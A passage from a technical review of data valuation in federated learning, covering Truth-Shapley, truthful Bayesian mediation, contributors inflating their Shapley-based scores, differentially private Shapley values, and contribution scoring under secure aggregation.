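Truth-Shapley, their proposed method, meets both conditions by calculating Shapley values twice. For n contributors, let D_C be all the data of the contributors in C, and let T be some of contributor i's blocks. The value that i would receive for supplying only T is

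$$u_i(T)=\frac1n\sum_{C\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\binom{n-1}{|C|}^{-1}\left[U(D_C\cup T)-U(D_C)\right].$$

Each contributor's total is the value of u_i on all its blocks, which equals the ordinary Shapley value when each contributor counts as a single player. A second Shapley calculation, with u_i as the utility, divides this total among the blocks. In the example, the bank alone gains 12 points, the shop alone 6 and the two together 18, so the bank receives 12 and the shop 6. The two subsets in which the bank got credit for a bad model no longer affect either total.

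Truth-Shapley is the only method that satisfies efficiency and linearity together with dummy and symmetry conditions both among contributors and among the blocks of one contributor. It does not require symmetry between blocks that belong to different contributors, so two identical blocks can have different values. Dropping that requirement removes one reward for cloning. In the earlier example of two identical samples, an owner who enters a sample twice still receives 5 points instead of 6.7, unless the owner can pose as two contributors. Truth-Shapley also needs fewer training runs. With three contributors and four blocks each, it requires 175 models instead of 4,095.

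The zeros in the table follow from Truth-Shapley's design. The simulated contributor misreported only on subsets where the weights rewarded it, and Truth-Shapley leaves no such subsets. The guarantee covers only each contributor's total, so a contributor can still shift credit among its own blocks, which matters if the server selects blocks individually. Methods such as ComFedSV treat each contributor as one player, so they avoid this problem without a second calculation.

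Sim, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness and Collaborative Fairness in Bayesian Learning*, take a different approach, in which each contributor submits its dataset once to a trusted mediator. This prevents a contributor from changing its data between subsets, but it could still submit duplicates, add noise or tailor its data to a known test set. The mediator therefore keeps its validation set T secret and defines utility as

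$$U(S)=\log p(T\mid S)-\log p(T),$$

the amount by which the data in S make the validation set more probable under a Bayesian model, one that expresses its uncertainty as probabilities. Duplicates make such a model overconfident, which lowers its expected score. Sim and colleagues prove that a contributor maximises its expected Shapley value, or any other semivalue, by being truthful if the others are truthful too. The contributors must also agree on the model and its starting assumptions. The main drawback is that they have to hand over their data, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

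### Raising a score during ordinary training

Truth-Shapley relies on contributors believing that their genuine data are best. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, showed that a contributor can raise its score by adding a small amount of artificial data to its real data during ordinary training.

The experiment simulated ten contributors, each holding images from only some of the classes, and valued them mainly with FedSV, which adds up Shapley values from each round. The contributor that ranked last when everybody was honest was the one that manipulated. The table gives its new rank and the change in the shared model's accuracy for three network designs.

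| Dataset | New rank (was 10th) | Change in accuracy, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2, 6, 4 | +0.8, +7.1, −1.9 |
| FashionMNIST | 6, 7, 5 | −0.9, −4.4, −3.6 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 6, 7, 6 | −2.9, +2.1, −2.4 |

In the most extreme case, the contributor's share of the total score rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. Gao and colleagues describe the contributor as moving into the upper half of the ranking, but this happened in only three of the nine settings. The shares also exaggerate the shift. Before calculating them, Gao and colleagues subtract the lowest score from all the others, which should give the last contributor a share of zero however close it was to the rest. (The 5.5% for a contributor in last place does not fit this description.)

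Accuracy usually changed little, so a server that monitored only accuracy could miss the manipulation. But when accuracy rises by 7 points, the contributor may have earned part of its higher score. The FashionMNIST results are clearer evidence of a faulty score, because the contributor's rank rose while the model got worse with all three designs.

Leave-one-out scores shifted in a similar way to FedSV scores, and the increase also appeared in federations of 7 to 15 contributors, not just ten. Contributors that already ranked near the top gained much less.

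Gao and colleagues tested one defence, which excludes updates that lie far from the others. It identified the manipulating contributor in at most 2% of rounds, while a random guess would succeed in 10%. The manipulated updates were apparently closer to the rest than many honest ones, which differ when contributors hold data from different classes. Gao and colleagues know of no defence designed specifically to protect contributors' scores.

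Scores can also mislead when nobody manipulates them. In *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025) gave five contributors image data with labels ranging from all correct to completely random. Under GTG-Shapley, the contributor with correct labels received 20.3% of the total score and the one with random labels 18.9%, a difference well within the variation between runs. A simpler score, based on how closely each update matched the combined one, usually ranked the contributors correctly. But when the server used Krum, a defence that adopts a single contributor's update in each round, the same score rated the contributor with random labels above the one with correct labels.

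Pejo and colleagues also simulated contributors that deliberately raised their own scores or lowered a rival's. In one test on census data, a contributor raised its GTG-Shapley score by 236% and its leave-one-out score by 2,120%, though both scores started close to zero. Such manipulation required access to the server's test data and to the other contributors' updates, so hiding either would make it harder.

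### What a value reveals about other people's data

A sample's value depends on the rest of the table, so publishing it can reveal what the rest contains. With two identical samples, an owner who knows that the sample is worth 10 on its own can infer from its Shapley value of 5 that somebody else has supplied the same information. FedValue's protected computation hides records while the parties calculate the scores, but it does not limit what people can infer from the finished scores.

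Differential privacy does set such a limit. A randomised calculation M is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one sample and any set of results O,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in O]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in O].$$

With ε = 1, one person's data can make a result at most 2.7 times as likely. The usual method is to add random noise in proportion to the sensitivity divided by ε, where the sensitivity is the largest change that one sample can cause. In the example, the sensitivity is at least 5, so the noise would have a standard deviation of at least 7, which is larger than the value it protects.

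Watson, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Shapley Values for Data Evaluation*, reduce the noise by using less of the data. They assume that adding one sample to a subset of size k changes its utility by at most c/k, where c is a constant. Regularised logistic regression and similar stable methods have this property. The algorithm has four steps:

1. Group the possible subsets by size.
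2. Sample many small subsets and few large ones, with a number proportional to 1/k² for size k.
3. Average the marginal contributions within each size, then average over the sizes.
4. Add random noise to the result.

Most of the sampled subsets are small, so any other person's sample rarely enters the calculation and needs less noise to protect it.

Watson and colleagues prove that the number of subsets needed for a given error, before adding noise, grows only logarithmically with the dataset's size. But the error is absolute, and Shapley values shrink as the dataset grows. With 1,000 samples and c = 1, every value is below about 0.01, so estimating them all as zero would meet an error limit of 0.01, which makes the experiments more informative than the guarantee.

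Those experiments used logistic regression and ε = 1. The rank correlation between private and non-private values was 0.89 on a diabetes dataset but only 0.61 on census data. Removing the samples with the highest private values still reduced accuracy faster than removing random ones. Watson and colleagues also left out subsets that did worse than random guessing, and Diehl and Wilson showed that this kind of choice can change the values. The theory does not extend to neural networks.

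The guarantee covers one released value at a time. Fu, Wang and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Challenges in Enabling Private Data Valuation*, distinguish between telling each owner the value of their own sample and publishing the whole list. In the first case, only the other owners' data needs protection. Publishing the list requires protecting every sample, and the privacy loss accumulates with each value released.

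Fu and colleagues are also sceptical about adding noise to ordinary Data Shapley values. They flipped one label in a small dataset of handwritten digits and re-estimated all the values. With the usual sampling of random orders, the largest change was 4.6 times the average size of a value. Some of this may be sampling error, but noise large enough to hide such a change would overwhelm most values. They see more promise in utilities that limit each sample's effect from the start, such as a nearest-neighbour method that ignores training samples beyond a fixed distance.

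Another option is to make the training private by limiting the size of each sample's gradient and adding noise to every update. Owners can then use the model's saved checkpoints to calculate a TracIn score for their own sample without further access to other people's data. Fu and colleagues compared the 100 highest-scoring samples with those from a model trained without noise. The overlap was 52% at ε = 68 and 47% at ε = 4, which is much stronger privacy. Because the overlap fell only slightly, part of the mismatch may come from ordinary differences between training runs, but they did not compare two models trained without noise. The private scores were still nearly as good for finding wrong labels.

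### Scoring updates the server cannot see

Individual model updates can reveal training data, so many federations use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn only the sum of the updates. This prevents the server from scoring contributors with methods such as ComFedSV, which need to compare models with and without a given contributor's update.

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* (Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues, 2026) works out what contributors can still calculate when they keep their data private. Each contributor knows its own update and the shared model before and after a round. It can add its update to the old model to see the effect of its contribution alone, or subtract it from the new model to see the result without it. With nine contributors, the federation can test 20 of the 512 possible subsets: the empty set, the full set, each contributor alone and each group of eight.

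Their first score, Fair-Private, averages a contributor's gain when it joins first and when it joins last:

$$\alpha_i=\tfrac12\left[U(N)-U(N\setminus\{i\})+U(\{i\})-U(\varnothing)\right].$$

It then rescales these averages so that they sum to U(N). But each contributor calculates its own average and could report a higher one.

The second score, Everybody-Else, has contributors evaluate each other. Contributor j reports

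$$r_j=\left[U(N)-U(\{j\})\right]+\left[U(N\setminus\{j\})-U(\varnothing)\right],$$

which measures what the others add with and without j. Contributor i's score is proportional to the sum of the reports from everybody except i. In a three-contributor example from the paper, A adds 0 to any group, B adds 1 and C adds 2:

| | Shapley value | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
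| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1.25 |

Everybody-Else ranks the contributors correctly but pays A even though A contributes nothing. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues consider this a minor drawback of preventing self-evaluation, but the drawback grows with the number of contributors. If contributions simply add up, a useless member of a group of nine receives 98% of an equal share, and one that supplies the entire gain receives only 112.5%. The score may be useful for ranking contributors, but paying them by it would divide the money almost equally.

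Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor can also manipulate Everybody-Else by understating its report. This lowers the others' scores and, because the scores must add up to a fixed total, raises the contributor's own share. In the example, A could double its score to 1.5. They suggest replacing the sum of the reports with a median or checking for unusual reports.

In tests on four image datasets with nine holders of samples, both scores ranked contributors much as the Shapley value from full retraining did, with rank correlations between 0.83 and 0.98. Leave-one-out, which is also compatible with secure aggregation, reached only 0.48 to 0.75. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtracted the lowest score and divided by the average before measuring how much the scores differed in size. This rescaling hides how nearly equal the Everybody-Else payments are.

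Both scores require every contributor to have the test data. This conflicts with Sim and colleagues' solution to misreporting, which depends on keeping the validation set secret. A federation that wants to hide individual updates therefore has to give up one of the main protections against contributors who tailor their data to the test.

None of these privacy experiments includes contributors who hold features. Only Zheng and colleagues' study covers feature holders, or data split by both sample and feature, but it deals with misreporting. The privacy methods for sample holders would need changes to work for feature holders. Secure aggregation adds up updates to the same parameters, but feature holders train different parts of a model. Differential privacy, as Watson and colleagues apply it, hides whether one sample is in the table. A feature holder's data appears in every sample, so the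 same guarantee would not hide whether that holder took part.
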